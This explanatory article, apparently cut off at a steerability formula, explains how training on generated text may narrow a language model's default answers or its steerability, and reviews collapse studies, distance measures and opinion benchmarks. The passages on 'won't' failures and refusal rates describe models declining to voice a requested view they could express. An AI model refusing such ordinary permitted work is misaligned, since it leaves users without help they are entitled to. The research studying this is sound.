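# Default output and steerability: two things a language model can lose when it is trained on generated text

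## Language models, neutral prompts and training on generated text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, the prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. This is why the same model often gives different answers to the same question, as Druck and Smith explain in *RAG Collapse* (2026).

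Developers trained the early models mostly on human-written text. By Druck and Smith's count, AI-generated articles now appear online in the same numbers as human-written ones, and later models will learn from some of them. Since 2023, researchers have studied how training on generated text affects the range of answers a model gives. On a contested question, it may affect which views the model expresses when the prompt doesn't request a particular one, and whether the model expresses a given view on request.

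### Probabilities that depend on the prompt

Suppose a survey asks whether a town should close its centre to cars, and 70% of residents say yes while 30% say no. Someone types the bare question into a language model, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. Someone else first tells the model to answer as a shopkeeper whose customers arrive by car. The same model, with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, now gives "no" a probability of 0.9. A model assigns probabilities to answers only in response to a prompt, so neither figure is what it "really thinks". Even details unrelated to the content of a question, such as the order of the options, can change the probabilities. To correct for this, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, put every two-option question to their models in both orders and averaged the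 probabilities.

The bare question is a neutral prompt because it names no perspective and follows no earlier conversation. The shopkeeper version is a persona prompt, which describes a person or group and tells the model to answer as them. A prompt can also ask for a view without using a persona. Dierking and colleagues describe a principle, such as prioritizing individual autonomy and personal choice, and instruct the model to follow it even where the model would otherwise recommend something else.

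The output also depends on how the software picks from the probabilities. If it samples at random, 1,000 runs of the bare question produce about 700 yeses. If it always takes the likelier answer, all 1,000 runs produce yes, even though no still has a probability of 0.3. Software can also adjust the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1.0 leaves them unchanged, while 0.3 turns a 70/30 split into roughly 94/6. A run of identical answers is therefore weak evidence about the underlying probabilities.

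Those probabilities come from training, usually in two stages. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and the result is a base model, which might continue a survey question with another survey question. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and three methods recur in the research:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs prompts with target responses and raises the probability of those responses.
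- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's preferences between responses, then pushes the language model towards high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving far from where it started.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective but fits the language model to the preference data directly, with no separate reward model.

All of these deliberately make some responses more likely at the expense of others. If most of the people who supply the preferences favour closing the town centre, post-training can raise the probability of "yes" on the bare question well above 0.7, and nothing in the standard procedure makes it stop at the residents' actual split.

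### Recursive training and model collapse

Recursive training means training each generation of a model partly or wholly on text that an earlier generation produced. The worry about it comes largely from a 2023 preprint by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that is little like the original and often has much less variety.

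Druck and Smith illustrate the mechanism with a die. In ten rolls of a fair die, there is about a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. If that happens, reweighting the die to match those rolls gives the 2 a probability of zero.

The town works the same way. Suppose the 30% who answer no include 1% of all residents who object because ambulances would lose their route. A model that reproduces the residents' answers perfectly writes 100 answers for its successor to learn from. The chance that none of them mentions ambulances is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, while the chance that all 100 say yes is practically zero. If the successor learns only the frequencies in those answers, a missing ambulance argument stays missing in every later generation, which is early collapse. In late collapse, every answer would be yes or, less probably given the starting split, every answer would be no. How long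 a view lasts depends on how common it was at the start. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show that, for distributions of this simple kind, the time to forget a word grows about linearly with the number of times it occurred in the original corpus.

A neural network is more than a table of frequencies, so Shumailov and colleagues consider two sources of error besides the finite sample. The network may lack the capacity to represent the true distribution, and the learning procedure may fail to find the best fit even where one exists.

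Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They first fine-tuned the model on the real text. Then they gave it each block of 64 tokens and had it predict the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They ran one series with none of the original data and another that mixed a random 10% of it into every generation. Performance fell in both, but only slightly in the second. Later generations produced more of the text that the first model already gave a high probability, and also some sequences that the first model would never have produced.

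Part of the narrowing may come from the method of generation, because the team used beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations instead of sampling at random. The decline also levelled off. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point to a curve in the preprint that shows the error on real text rising, then falling to a plateau about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's error.

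Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned a different assumption, that each generation's text replaces everything before it. They trained sequences of small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (so the "real" data were themselves synthetic). When each new batch of stories replaced the last, the error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation, faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1.0. When they kept the original stories and added every new batch to them, the error stayed level or fell. This held for every model size they tried. For linear regression, they also proved that the error under accumulation stays below a fixed bound however many generations follow, whereas under replacement it grows without limit.

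Error of this kind is an average over all the test data, though, so it can stay low even after the ambulance argument has disappeared. An experiment in the same paper, with models that generate pictures of faces, suggests this can happen. Accumulation slowed the decline a great deal, and the faces still varied along major lines such as gender, but details like glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. Keeping the original data prevents the worst of the decline but doesn't guarantee that everything in the data survives.

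The literature of 2025 and 2026 has mostly qualified both findings. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, some of them in conflict. Two teams disagreed about the same curve, on which an image model's error doubled and then flattened. One team called it collapse because the error had risen at all, and the other denied it because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider wholesale replacement unrealistic, since existing internet data remain available after a model is trained, and they expect no catastrophic fall in the average performance of frontier models. They do expect models to lose real tail data, but say that how much and how fast is unclear. (Schaeffer is also an author of the accumulation paper, so this is not an independent verdict on it.) They also knew of no work on how the loss of tails, as opposed to average error,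 relates to whether new data replace old data or accumulate alongside them, which is the important question for minority views.

A theoretical paper, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), attributes collapse to unstable data sources rather than to synthetic data as such. In its analysis, a model that learns only from another model's output need not collapse if that other model draws only on stable sources.

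### What passes from one generation to the next

Results in this field depend heavily on two choices that experimenters make at the start. One concerns the data. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, set four arrangements side by side:

- each generation learns only from the synthetic data of the one before;
- the original data and all synthetic data accumulate;
- each generation learns from the original data plus the latest synthetic batch;
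- each generation learns from newly collected real data plus synthetic data.

They point out that in every arrangement but the last, all information about the world comes from one fixed batch of real data, and generated text cannot add to it. For the last arrangement, they work out how heavily to weight the real data. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data in each round, the best weight on the real data is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.62. These results concern statistical models much simpler than a language model, so the exact number matters less than the finding that simply pooling the two kinds of data is never optimal in their setting.

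The quantity of generated text also matters. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat recursive training as a random walk in which larger samples produce smaller steps. In their simplest case, estimating the mean of a bell curve from purely synthetic data, the error grows without limit if the sample size is constant, but stays within twice the error of a single fit to real data if the sample doubles each round. They show that for unbiased estimation, the sample must grow faster than linearly to keep the error bounded. A control experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues is consistent with this. They replaced the data each round but let the synthetic set grow linearly, to the size it would have had under accumulation, and the models still got worse, though more slowly.

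The other choice is which weights each generation starts from. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started every generation from random weights, so each model learned only from its training text. *Break Step* (2026) instead fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model each time, so "only text crosses generations". A third option is to continue training the previous generation's weights. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compared the second and third options by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on professional biographies. They call restarting from the same checkpoint "iterative" and continuing from the last one "recursive". These names can be confusing, because earlier work that Schaeffer and colleagues discuss uses "iterative retraining" for continuing from the predecessor's weights. As of early 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no frontier model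 that a laboratory had built this way.

| Study | Training text in each generation | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Latest synthetic text, with or without 10% of the original | A pre-trained model |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Latest synthetic text alone, or the original plus all synthetic text so far | Random |
| *Break Step* | Latest synthetic text | A fresh copy of the base model |
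| Proskurina and colleagues | Latest synthetic text, in some runs with human-written openings | The same checkpoint every time, or the previous generation's weights |

Whether a model retains the argument of the residents who worry about ambulances may depend as much on its starting weights as on its training data. If each model starts from random weights, it cannot learn an argument that has dropped out of the training text. If each model starts from the base model's weights, and the base model learned the argument from human text, some trace of it may survive fine-tuning on text that never mentions it. If training continues from the previous model's weights, the changes accumulate, and Proskurina and colleagues note that old synthetic data still affect the model through its parameters even after the data have been discarded.

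The founding experiments leave this question open because neither team tried a persona prompt. Shumailov and colleagues had their models continue Wikipedia text, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues computed the error on held-out stories. Output can also narrow when the model itself has lost nothing. Druck and Smith had models answer questions from web pages, replaced or supplemented those pages with articles the same models had written, and repeated this for several rounds without retraining. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same response every time. Since its weights had not changed, restoring the original pages would presumably have restored the original variety.

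Recursive training does change the weights, so the inference fails. Suppose that after ten generations a model always answers yes to the bare question about the town centre. It may have lost view B, or it may still express it when given the shopkeeper prompt.

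## Default output and steerability defined and told apart

Telling which of the two has happened requires a second prompt in addition to the bare question. The second prompt asks for view B, the case against closing the town centre, where view A is the case for closing it. The bare question measures the model's default output, and the second prompt measures its steerability.

Let x be a question in neutral form and y an answer to it. The default output distribution, p(y | x), gives the probability of each answer when the prompt names no perspective, group or user. Let a be a perspective. The steered output, p(y | x, a), gives the probability of each answer when the prompt also asks for a. Steerability is how faithfully the steered output expresses a.

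Whether a response is faithful depends on the request. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a response faithful if it is consistent with the requested perspective or follows from it. A faithful model asked to answer as an opponent of the closure argues against it every time. But if the prompt asks for one of the town's shopkeepers, and 90% of them oppose the closure, a model that opposes it every time overstates their opposition. Sorensen and colleagues call the ability to reflect a requested perspective steerable pluralism, and distinguish it from distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a named population does.

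Many different wordings can ask for the same perspective a. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a persona from the set of system prompts (instructions placed ahead of the user's question) that request it. A model may respond to one wording and not to another, so p(y | x, a) has a definite value only for a fixed wording.

### The default as a mixture of perspectives

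A simple formula shows how the default could narrow while steerability survives:

p(y | x) = Σₐ w(a | x) · p(y | x, a)

Here w(a | x) is the mixing weight of perspective a on question x, and the weights add up to 1. The model behaves as if it first drew a perspective at random using these weights and then answered from it.

Suppose there are only two perspectives, a supporter who always says yes and an opponent who says no 95% of the time. With a mixing weight of about 32% on the opponent, the default output is no 30% of the time, the same rate as among the residents. If training cuts that weight to about 1%, the default output is no only about 1% of the time. The opponent component is unchanged, so a prompt that selects it would still get no 95% of the time.

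Under the formula, a model can also lose steerability while its default output stays the same. If training blurs the two components until each outputs "no" 30% of the time, the default stays at 30% whatever the mixing weights are, and asking for the opponent doesn't change the rate.

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) apply a formula of this kind to base models, with an integral in place of the sum. The components are authors' hidden states, such as emotions, beliefs and goals. The formula is true of human text, because averaging over everyone who might have written a line gives the overall distribution of lines. Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards those of its training text, so a base model would have the same form if the text were representative and training fully converged. Kang and colleagues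 present this as an idealised limit. They don't extend the formula to assistants. Instruction tuning aims at a single consistent voice, and they say the resulting models no longer have a simple description as mixtures.

Even in a base model, the answers under a persona prompt are still a mixture. The shopkeeper prompt narrows the range of possible authors, but Kang and colleagues point out that a few demographic traits fit many different people.

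More generally, a neural network need not satisfy the formula, because it computes its output for each prompt separately. Suppose a network answers no 30% of the time to the bare question, never under a supporter prompt, and 5% of the time under an opponent prompt. Every weighted average of 0% and 5% lies between them, so no mixing weights give 30%. A successful fit wouldn't prove much either, because with two answers and two perspectives, some mixing weights fit whenever the default lies between the two steered outputs.

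The formula does hold for some systems. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) describes one in which a small gating network uses the question to assign mixing weights to a set of persona prompts, and a language model answers under one of them. An engineer could change the mixing weights without changing the answers under each persona. A single network has no such separate control, because training that changes its default output adjusts the same parameters that produce its answers to persona prompts.

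*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant persona to a direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Both deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can push the model away from the assistant end of this direction. This suggests that a request moves the model along a line rather than selecting a perspective from a list.

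A related formula holds for any model. If we sort the default answers by the view each expresses, the probability of an answer is exactly the frequency of its view times the answer's probability within that view. Dierking and colleagues sort answers this way in a theorem about a training objective they propose. Under idealised conditions, the best solution changes how often each view appears but keeps the distribution of answers within each view. Because the theorem concerns unprompted answers, we can't infer from it what a model will do when someone asks for a view. The mixture formula helps in thinking about the distinction, but we need experiments to find out whether a particular network behaves that way.

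### Four models and one question

The two properties can come apart in both directions. Take four hypothetical models and put the town's question to each, first neutrally and then with a request for view B:

| Model | Default, yes/no | Says no when asked for view B | Distance of default from residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70/30 | 95% | 0 |
| 2 | 99/1 | 95% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 70/30 | 30% | 0 |
| 4 | 99/1 | 5% | 0.29 |

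The last column gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For models 2 and 4 it is (|0.99 − 0.70| + |0.01 − 0.30|) / 2 = 0.29.

Model 1's default output matches the residents, and the model follows the request. Model 2 follows the request just as well, but its default output has collapsed. Model 3's default output matches the residents, but the model does not follow the request. Model 4's default output has collapsed, and the model barely responds to the request.

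A test of the default alone gives models 1 and 3 the same score, and models 2 and 4 the same score. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it only improves the estimate of p(y | x), which is identical within each pair. The test also ranks model 3 above model 2, although model 2 would be much more useful to a resident who wanted help with a leaflet against the closure.

A test that only requests view B cannot tell model 1 from model 2. Model 4 answers yes 99% of the time without any prompting, so it could look perfectly steerable in a test that only requests view A. To avoid this, Dierking and colleagues count a question as steerable only if the model favours the requested answer in both directions.

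### From representativeness to default collapse

The distinction goes back at least to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), in which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from US opinion polls to nine language models. They measure representativeness by comparing a model's default output with the answers of the US public or of a particular group. To measure steerability, they add a description of the group to the prompt and compare the output with that group's answers. They word the description in three ways (as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, and as an instruction to pretend) and keep whichever works best on each question.

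A model can score differently on default output and steerability. Where Democrats and Republicans disagree, a single default output cannot match both groups, but the model could still be highly steerable towards both because each group gets its own prompt.

Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance rather than total variation because survey answers often come in an order, and the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the answers are. If everyone surveyed answered "a great deal", a model that always output "a fair amount" would be as far from them under total variation as one that always output "not at all". When the only answers are yes and no, the two distances are equal.

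One weakness of their steerability score is that it credits a model for already resembling the group before the request. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, instead measure movement away from the model's baseline. They separate two reasons why a model may seldom give a requested answer: its baseline may be far from that answer, or the request may have little effect even where the model has room to move. Movement alone can also mislead. The request moves model 2 by 94 percentage points and model 1 by only 65, yet both end up at 95%, so it makes sense to report the baseline and the steered result together.

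In October 2026, Dierking and colleagues gave the two losses separate names. A model shows default collapse when, in ordinary use, its answers concentrate on one perspective and rarely express others. It shows steerability loss when instructions to take another perspective work less well, so that the model needs stronger or less natural prompting to express that perspective, or doesn't express it at all. Dierking and colleagues state that both losses vary in degree and that neither implies the other.

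Their example of desirable behaviour is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default and switches when it learns that the user is vegan, which is the pattern of model 2. The pattern of model 3 is harder to find in practice, though Santurkar and colleagues report something close to half of it. Describing a group to ada, an early OpenAI base model, didn't bring its answers closer to that group's. But ada lacked the other half of the pattern, a default that matches the public.

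### Models that can't and models that won't

Suppose a model could write the case against the closure but declines when asked. Its steerability is low by the definition used here, because the request has little effect. Anyone trying to fix this would still want to know that the cause is refusal rather than inability.

Dierking and colleagues call it a "can't" failure if the model cannot tell which answer matches the requested view, and a "won't" failure if it can tell but doesn't give that answer. To separate the two, they give the model two tasks with the same question and the same two answers. In one, the model is told to follow a view and choose an answer. In the other, it reads a description of the view and has to identify the answer that expresses it. They count a "won't" failure if the model gets only the first task wrong, and a "can't" failure if it gets both wrong.

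Refusals can also distort the steering score. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for view B, refuses 900, and says no in 95 of the other 100. A researcher who drops the refusals gets a score of 95%, the same as for model 1, while one who counts them gets 9.5%. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the opinion distribution but measure the refusal rate separately.

The recognition test works best for multiple choice, where giving an answer takes no more skill than recognizing it. With free text, a model might correctly identify the shopkeeper's answer but still be unable to write a convincing paragraph defending it. Someone relying on the test would mistake that inability for a "won't" failure.

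Li and colleagues try to create a similar gap on purpose by altering a model's parameters so that it can no longer easily act out a harmful persona, such as one that agrees with everything the user says. The altered model may still be able to describe the persona. So a model that can describe or recognise a view may not be able to voice it.

Dierking and colleagues found the reverse failure in some models, which no longer picked the opposing answer from a list but could still argue for it in their own words. Anyone making a claim about steerability should therefore state whether the model had to choose an answer or write one.

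### Balanced answers and caricatures

Another awkward case is a model that always answers "people disagree". It leans neither way, so it would count as balanced on a score that measures only lean. But if "people disagree" is treated as a third answer, the residents' distribution is (0.7, 0.3, 0) and the model's is (0, 0, 1). The total variation distance between them is 1, the largest possible mismatch.

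Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers, so the bare remark that people disagree isn't an example of that either. A response that set out the arguments about deliveries, air quality and ambulances might qualify. The remark also doesn't show how steerable a model is, because one model may drop it when someone asks for view B while another may repeat it. Dierking and colleagues rate free-text answers on a seven-point scale between two opposing views, and a neutral score of 4 under a steering instruction means that the answer did not follow the instruction.

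A caricature is the opposite problem. The request has a large effect, but the result is still unfaithful. When asked to answer as a shopkeeper, the model always says no and always gives the same reason, that customers come by car. Of the real shopkeepers, 10% favour closing the centre, and the opponents have other reasons as well. Santurkar and colleagues saw a similar caricature in the default output of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. By their analysis, the model had converged on the most common opinions of liberals and moderates and lost the variety within those groups.

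Persona prompts carry the same risk. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can stereotype the people they represent, and Kang and colleagues argue that telling an assistant to play a persona produces stereotyped answers. To detect this stereotyping, a researcher needs to know what actual shopkeepers think and how much they differ from one another, because measuring how far the answers moved won't reveal it. For many perspectives, nobody has collected such data.

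### How much prompting it takes

Some models need a page of examples before they express a view. That some prompt eventually works is a very weak test of steerability. Miehling and colleagues cite a theorem that, if language models perform Bayesian inference, some prompt can amplify any behaviour the model already has, but the theorem gives no method for finding that prompt.

The mixture formula shows why the length of the prompt matters. Suppose that each example in the prompt is three times as likely to come from an opponent of the closure as from a supporter, and that the model updates its mixing weights by Bayes' rule. Each example then triples the odds of the opponent's view. If that view starts with a mixing weight of 32%, three examples raise it above 90%. If it starts at 1%, seven are needed. A collapsed default can therefore make a model harder to steer by example even if every component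 is intact. A direct instruction may avoid this problem if the model follows it. If the mixing weight is exactly zero, no number of examples will bring the view back.

Examples can also supply a view that the model wouldn't have produced. If the prompt already contains the case against the closure, the model may only have to copy it. Miehling and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing the steering statements and the test questions from separate sets. They list some statements in the system prompt as principles to follow, such as "It makes me feel good to help other people", and then ask whether the model would say something else on the same theme. Listing more statements generally shifts the model's answers further, though not always.

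The kind of prompt matters as well as its length. Kang and colleagues argue that life stories and samples of a person's dialogue can bind a base model to a persona. A base model that responds poorly to "pretend to be a shopkeeper" might still be good at continuing an interview with a shopkeeper, so a researcher who tried only the instruction could underestimate how steerable it is.

A view that no prompt can obtain is at the far end of the scale. Li and colleagues define a persona as inaccessible if its expression stays at or below a chosen tolerance for every prompt that requests it and every question where it could appear. Nobody can try every prompt, and their evaluation uses five new wordings of the instruction on 50 new questions for each persona. A finding that a view is gone therefore means only that the prompts tried did not produce it.

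Steerability comes in degrees. If one model produces an argument for view B after a single sentence of prompting and another does so only after seven examples, both can produce it, but the second is less steerable. A single success rate hides that difference unless the amount and kind of prompting are also given. It is more informative to report how often the model produces the requested view after one sentence, after a few examples and after a full page.

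## Tests of population match and of steering

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. When a model is asked to answer as an opponent of the closure, any clear "no" counts, but to score its answers as a shopkeeper, a tester has to collect many of them and compare their distribution with the opinions of real shopkeepers.

### One comparison with two prompts

As Sorensen and colleagues define it, distributional pluralism is relative to a population G and a prompt x. If p_G(y | x) is the share of G's members who give answer y, it requires:

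p(y | x) = p_G(y | x) for every y

Steerable pluralism is relative to a set of attributes A, which can include groups of people, schools of thought and particular values, and it requires a faithful response for every a in A. (Overton pluralism needs other tests.)

So a model is pluralistic only with respect to a particular population or set of perspectives. It may match the town's residents but not the country's, or follow a request for a utilitarian answer but not for a shopkeeper's. The choice of population is contentious. Sorensen and colleagues ask whom a general assistant such as ChatGPT ought to match, and note that a model that matches a population will repeat that population's harmful opinions as often as its members voice them. For many open-ended questions, there may be no data on how often people give each answer.

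The definition of distributional pluralism allows any prompt x. If x is only the question, comparing the model's answers with those of group G measures the default output. If x begins with "answer as a member of group G", the same comparison measures steering, and the model must reproduce the group's whole spread of opinion, not only its typical answer.

Suppose the town's survey asks whether closing the centre to cars would be a good thing and offers four answers. The figures are percentages:

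| | Definitely | Probably | Probably not | Definitely not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Model, bare question | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Shopkeepers | 3 | 7 | 30 | 60 |
| Model, asked to answer as a shopkeeper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The Wasserstein distance is the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other, with each percentage point multiplied by the number of steps it moves. To turn the model's default into the residents' answers, we move 30 points from "probably" one step to "definitely", 10 points one step to "probably not", and 10 points two steps to "definitely not". The distance is 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.60. Santurkar and colleagues divide this by its largest possible value, the number of answers minus one, and subtract the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. The default scores 1 − 0.60/3 = 0.80.

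For the steering test, we compare the shopkeepers' answers with the model's answers as a shopkeeper. Here 30 points move one step, 7 move two and 3 move three, which gives an average of 0.53 steps and a score of 0.82. The model's default answers would score only 0.51 against the shopkeepers, so the request brings the model much closer to them.

A model that ignored the question and gave each answer 25% of the time would score 0.83 against the residents, better than our model's 0.80, so raw scores like these mean little without such a baseline.

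### What each distance registers

Sorensen and colleagues list several measures that a tester could use, including Jensen-Shannon divergence, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the Wasserstein distance. They also recommend comparing distributions rather than average answers. A town split evenly between "definitely" and "definitely not" has the same average as one split evenly between "probably" and "probably not", even though opinions in the first town are stronger.

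The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the sum over answers of P(y) · log₂(P(y)/Q(y)). If P is the population and Q is the model, it becomes infinite as soon as the model gives zero probability to an answer that someone in the population gives. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

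The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the yes/no version of the town's question, the residents split 70/30 and a collapsed model splits 99/1, so their average, M, is 84.5/15.5. The two KL terms are 0.096 and 0.187, and the divergence is their average, about 0.14. Like total variation, it ignores the order of the answers, so it suits questions such as "which of these is your main reason?" better than questions with a scale.

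Apart from KL, these measures barely change when a model loses a rare view. If 1% of residents raise the ambulance objection and a model never does, the total variation distance rises by at most 0.01. If everything else matches, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.005. A model can therefore match a population almost perfectly on these measures and still have lost the rare views that early model collapse removes first.

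### Opinion polls as the standard

Santurkar and colleagues ran both versions of the test in 2023. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls and the answers of 60 US demographic groups. They read the probability of each answer letter directly from the models instead of sampling answers.

On the neutral prompt, all nine models were further from the US public as a whole than any of the 60 groups was. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. All the models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services.

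The team then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved closer to the group in the prompt, but only modestly. In most cases the match improved by about the same factor for every group, so a group that a model had matched badly by default was still matched worse than the others after steering.

Even these modest gains may be somewhat overstated. For each question, the steered score uses whichever of three prompt wordings best matches the group's real answers, while the default score uses a single prompt. The best of three attempts will usually score higher than a single attempt, even if the wording only changes the answers at random.

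The models are long out of date, but later teams have reused the questions and the design. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, a 2025 study of persona prompts, two of the five models tested were further from the real answers than a random baseline was.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

The way a researcher extracts a distribution from a model can matter as much as the prompt. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three methods:

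- reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters;
- having the model write a sequence of 30 answers, as if it were sampling from the group;
- having the model state the percentages in text, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%".

They first tested the model on a biased coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads, so the model needed no knowledge of people. The percentages the model stated and its sequences of 30 flips came much closer to the given bias than its probabilities for a single flip did.

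They then tested five models on US poll questions, questions from international surveys, and a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read particular books. The prompts asked each model to simulate a demographic group. The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's real answers for two of the models, so lower is better:

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
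|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Percentages stated in text | 0.229 | 0.244 |

Giving every answer the same probability, which requires no information about the group, would score 0.363. Both models did worse than that by the first method and better by the other two. Meister and colleagues attribute this partly to probabilities concentrated on one or two answers.

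Some of the difference in error between sequences and stated percentages is sampling noise. Even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. That noise affects every model, but the gap varied widely between models. Going from stated percentages to a sequence raised the error by 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe opinion distributions more accurately than they can sample from them.

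They call the letter probabilities misleading because these understate how well a model can describe a group. That is a fair complaint if the goal is to simulate a survey, and they suggest having the model state the percentages and then drawing answers with a separate random number generator. But the letter probabilities are more relevant to measuring a model's default output. A user who asks for one coin flip gets a draw from the model's next-token probabilities, however well the model can describe the coin. Similarly, a model might correctly state that 30% of residents oppose the closure and still answer yes 99% of the time.

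Asking a model to state percentages is also an indirect test of steerability. If a model puts opposition among shopkeepers at 90%, it has some information about shopkeepers, but this is closer to recognition than to answering as one of them.

The same study compared steering by a persona instruction alone with steering by the instruction plus the group's real answer distributions for the five most similar questions. Adding the distributions helped every model except GPT-3.5, and it also helped human participants who attempted the same task. Steering worked less well for the books than for the US poll questions, which suggests that a model may follow a persona on openly political questions but stop following it when the connection is less direct.

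On the US polls and the books, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.204, lower than the 0.250 for the human participants' stated guesses. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because people are known to be poor at predicting the opinions of the opposing party, and nobody would base a social survey on such guesses.

### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, extended this kind of test to 20 datasets and 45 models. The questions cover moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality as well as political opinion, and the respondents come from more than 130 countries. Their score measures how much better a model does than the uniform answer:

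S = 100 · (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

P is the human distribution, Q is the model's and U gives every answer the same probability. TV is the total variation distance. Take the 70/30 residents again, whose distance from a 50/50 split is 0.20. A model that answers 60/40 is 0.10 away and scores 50. A model that answers 99/1 is 0.29 away and scores −45, so by this measure a collapsed answer is worse than a shrug. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the dataset's average distance from the uniform answer, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

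Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models generally did better. More reasoning before the answer didn't help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.5, with a 4,000-token reasoning budget. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so we can infer little from the ranking about the strongest models of late 2026.

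SimBench has two parts. The first covers 7,167 cases, and its prompts describe the people who took part in the original study, for example US workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Hu and colleagues call this the default grouping. The second covers 6,343 cases and narrows the group by one characteristic, such as age or religion. Both parts therefore measure how a model responds to a request, and neither measures its default output, which is what it answers when the prompt names nobody.

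Five leading models were 1.3 to 4.6 points less accurate when the group was narrowed. The loss was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and political affiliation or ideology (5.0), the attributes that matter most on contested questions, and small for age (1.5) and gender (1.2). Hu and colleagues regard these losses as an upper bound because they chose questions on which demographic groups differ most.

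In SimBench, assistants stated their distributions as percentages in text, while base models supplied token probabilities. Hu and colleagues chose the method that suits each kind of model and found that stated percentages consistently gave better results for assistants. The assistants' scores therefore mainly reflect what they can report about a group. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, as one would expect if the task depends largely on knowledge.

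Scores also varied by subject, with the models doing best on ordinary survey questions about attitudes and worse on choices, such as risky bets and moral dilemmas. On questionnaires about Machiavellianism and conspiracy beliefs, even the best models often did worse than the uniform answer. Hu and colleagues connect this to other research suggesting that safety training inhibits models from simulating unusual or disreputable views. If so, a low score on these questionnaires might reflect the effects of safety training rather than a lack of knowledge about such views.

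### Movement from the baseline

None of these results shows how a model responds as the amount of prompting grows. Miehling and colleagues measure this without any human population. They use 32 traits and attitudes, such as agreeableness or the belief that the end justifies the means, and vary the steering budget k, the number of statements in the system prompt that express the trait. Their steerability index for the positive direction is:

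γ⁺ = [W(p, p̂⁺) − W(pₖ, p̂⁺)] / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻)

W is the Wasserstein distance, p is the model's baseline and pₖ is its behaviour after k statements. The extremes p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ are how the model would behave if all its answers expressed the trait or its opposite, respectively. The index is how far the statements moved the model towards the extreme, as a share of the whole range.

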